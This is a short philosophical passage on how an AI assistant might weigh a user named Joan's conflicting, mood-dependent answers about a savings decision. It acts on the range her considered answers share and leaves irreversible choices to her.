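Asking Joan which mood should govern respects her authority over her own life, but her reply may also depend on her mood, so the AI should ask her in all three. If she says every time that nobody should rely on what she decides while lying awake over the mortgage, she disowns her frightened answer even when frightened, much as Fred disowns his hatred, and the AI has a good reason to set aside the 1%. If she also defends June's answer in June and November's in November, the range narrows to between 10% and 25%, and asking can't narrow it further.

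The AI could then give the 10% that both remaining answers support, put the other 15% in an account that Joan can reopen, and ask her again in a year. This is easy with money because it can be divided and held. If the choice were permanent and allowed no partial step, the AI would have to postpone it for as long as waiting did less harm than choosing wrongly, and leave the final decision to Joan.
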